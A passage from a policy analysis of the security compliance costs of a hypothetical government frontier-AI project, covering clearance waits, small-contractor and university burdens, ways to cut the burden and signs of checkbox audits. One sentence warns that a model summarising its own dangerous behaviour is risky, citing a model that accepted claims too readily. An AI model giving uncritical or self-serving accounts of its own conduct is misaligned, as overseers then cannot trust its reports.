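With the 197-day wait and the audit fees included, compliance costs about $55 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the project's spending. Waiting for clearances accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. The original guess of 200 days was very close for Secret clearances, so further research on waiting times would change the estimate little. The share of output that recruits lose while they wait affects it more, and nobody seems to have measured that share for AI researchers.

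The compliance budget depends mainly on how many people need a clearance, which the project largely controls through its classification guide. The guide drafted earlier reserves Secret for the weights, a few kinds of test detail and the most valuable methods. If about 100 people handle that material and 15 percent of them leave each year, the project has to clear only 15 replacements a year, and the total budget falls to about $9 million. The first year would cost more because all 100 people would need clearances, and the time they spend waiting for them would cost about $16 million.

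The budget still leaves out the cost of idle computers. The project spends $3.2 billion a year on computing, or $8.8 million a day. If every machine stood idle for a week while the board studied a safety case, the project would waste $61 million, more than the entire $55 million budget. It can avoid most of that waste by scheduling smaller experiments for those periods and sending the board its evidence early. When companies complain about the burden of oversight, overseers should ask how much comes from paperwork and how much from waiting for a decision.

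### Small partners and universities

Many compliance costs hardly depend on a firm's size. The Defense Department estimated in 2023 that proving compliance at CMMC's second level, with an outside assessment every three years, would cost a small firm about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Spread over three years, that is more than 1 percent of revenue for a supplier with yearly sales of $3 million, but negligible for a large defence company. At the first level, a small firm would pay nearly $6,000 and a large one about $4,000, according to DefenseScoop.

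According to GAO, the Department of Defense (DOD) concluded that its CMMC programme would have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small organisations. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, had raised their concerns before the rule was final (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024). *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025) reports that DOD responded by phasing in the requirements over three years, partly to limit the financial effect on small firms. The phase-in gives these firms time to prepare but doesn't make the assessment cheaper. DOD expected the rule to affect 1,104 small organisations in its first year and 229,818 by its fourth, according to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*.

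Contractors complained at the March meeting that DCSA evaluates universities as if they were commercial companies, although the two are structured differently. A professor who wants to study why a safeguard failed may have no secure building, no security officer and several foreign students. If the example project holds her to the same requirements as a company that trains models, it will probably lose both her help and her criticism.

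A shared facility can remove much of the fixed cost. A 2025 US law created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a commercial provider's approved systems, so they don't have to build their own. The example project could open a secure room at one of its laboratories to visiting researchers and pay for it from the common budget. The professor would still need a clearance, and a single shared site would be an attractive target for spies.

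### When a burden is worth its price

The usual reply to complaints about cost is that one serious failure would cost far more. That justifies a set of rules only if the amount by which they lower the yearly chance of failure, multiplied by the loss from that failure, exceeds what they cost. If losing the weights would cost the example project $4 billion, a burden of $55 million is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 1.4 percentage points. That chance was 15 percent in the earlier leak model, so the rules would have to bring it below 13.6 percent.

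The required reduction in risk seems achievable for the rules as a whole, and it would be much smaller if a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people. But anyone can justify any rule this way by imagining a large enough disaster. The project should therefore apply the test to each rule separately and ask how that rule would prevent the failure.

Clearing all 300 recruits does badly on this test. The official who heads the Defense Department's clearance appeals office says about 98 percent of US clearance applications and reinvestigations succeed, so the process might turn away six of the 300, at about $8 million per rejection. Vetting also deters some dishonest people from applying, and $8 million would be a low price for stopping a spy who could reach the weights. But most of the 300 could never reach them, so the project could probably prevent more theft by spending the same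 money on guarding the servers.

### Ways to cut the burden

Clearing fewer people saves the most, but the project can also let recruits start work before their full investigations finish. A preliminary determination allows this once a recruit passes quick checks of forms, fingerprints and key records. About 80 percent of vetted US government workers can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, preliminary determinations took about 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those requiring Secret clearances.

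If the example project's recruits lost 60 percent of their output for 11 days and 20 percent for the remaining 186, the cost of clearing all 300 would fall from $49 million to $18 million. The saving depends on having useful unclassified work for the recruits. A preliminary determination doesn't by itself give them access to secret files. An interim Secret clearance covers most of those files but not Restricted Data, which matters at a weapons laboratory. It also gives people access before their background investigations are finished, so nobody with only an interim clearance should be able to copy the model weights.

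The government can also speed up its own steps. An Air Force pilot program cut the time needed to give contractors' staff access to certain intelligence material by 60 to 80 percent, and a Defense Department official valued the recovered work at about $100 million a year. That sum measures billable hours rather than useful output, but it supports the view that waiting is expensive. People who already hold a clearance can move between jobs within the Defense Department in about two days, but few of them know how to train a frontier model. For new partners, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency aims to vet 90 percent of companies and their foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a complete application, though it doesn't guarantee that timeline.

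Sending one report to several recipients saves less money but spares the technical staff extra work. The example project's quarterly scorecard goes to six recipients. If five of them each wanted a separate version that took 300 hours, the extra work for seven reports would cost $1.6 million, as much as the reports themselves. A common format also makes it harder to tell different overseers different things. However, any mistake then reaches everyone, and a minister and an auditor rarely need the same detail. The project can give all recipients the same facts and add short annexes where they need different detail, and each recipient should still be free to ask its own questions.

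Duties can also rise with risk. Mitch and colleagues call this principle proportionality and found it in the security rules of other dangerous industries. In the example project, a university that writes test questions but never sees the model could keep a simple log and report incidents, while a company that stores the weights would accept inspections and break-in tests. But partners have a reason to describe themselves as low-risk, and their access tends to grow over time. The project should therefore base each partner's duties on the access its own computers record.

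Partners can save time by accepting one another's audits. If an existing security certificate could replace half of one audit, the example project would save 5,000 staff hours, or $750,000. US contractors complain that agencies don't reliably accept one another's approvals of secure facilities because each agency interprets the risk differently. The example project's partners should therefore agree on one standard before the first audit. They should still repeat a few tests, since an error in a shared audit misleads every partner that relies on it.

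AI systems can draft the reports, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where possible. If AI drafting halved the time each report takes, the example project would save about $0.8 million. Using AI to fill in computing totals from machine logs is fairly low-risk because someone can check the numbers. Having a model summarise its own dangerous behaviour is riskier, given that OpenAI's model accepted claims too readily in the Hugging Face investigation. Faster drafting may also encourage officials to ask for more reports, which people then have to read.

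Rules accumulate unless someone removes them. US agencies must get White House approval for most of their forms and surveys at least every three years. The example project could let each reporting duty expire after two years unless the board renews it and names a decision that the reports informed. This would work badly for rules that mainly deter, because if a rule prevented every theft, there would be no incidents to cite in its favor. Access logs and inspections should therefore stay in force until someone makes a case for removing them.

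A review can also shorten a duty without ending it. US contractors persuaded DCSA to accept a one-hour course on insider threats instead of a five-hour one. If all 1,500 of the example project's staff had to take such a course every year, the shorter version would save $900,000, more than the AI drafting would.

### How empty compliance shows itself

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", completed without anyone learning whether the model is safe. The experience of the US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) shows how this happens. Since 2011, ISOO has required US agencies to inspect their own classification programmes and report the results every year. By 2018 agencies were complaining that the reports took too long, and ISOO found that the quality of their written answers varied so widely that it couldn't properly oversee some of them. Many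 agencies still hadn't adopted a 2009 requirement to judge relevant staff partly on how well they handle classified information.

Identical wording from one quarter to the next is an obvious sign, especially when the models have changed. Another is a risk scale that gives everything the same score. Contractors told the March meeting that a government tool under development for assessing electronic eavesdropping risk was heading towards rating every situation as high risk. A company that gets the highest rating whatever it does has no reason to improve, and its security staff can't tell which room to fix first.

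Auditors should also be suspicious if partners always submit on the last permitted day, if lawyers write most of the text, or if no audit ever finds a fault. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so the second government body could check by picking one number from each quarterly report and asking the engineer responsible to reproduce it while an inspector watches. If the engineer can't, or if the partner can't identify who produced the number, the report probably doesn't describe the actual work.
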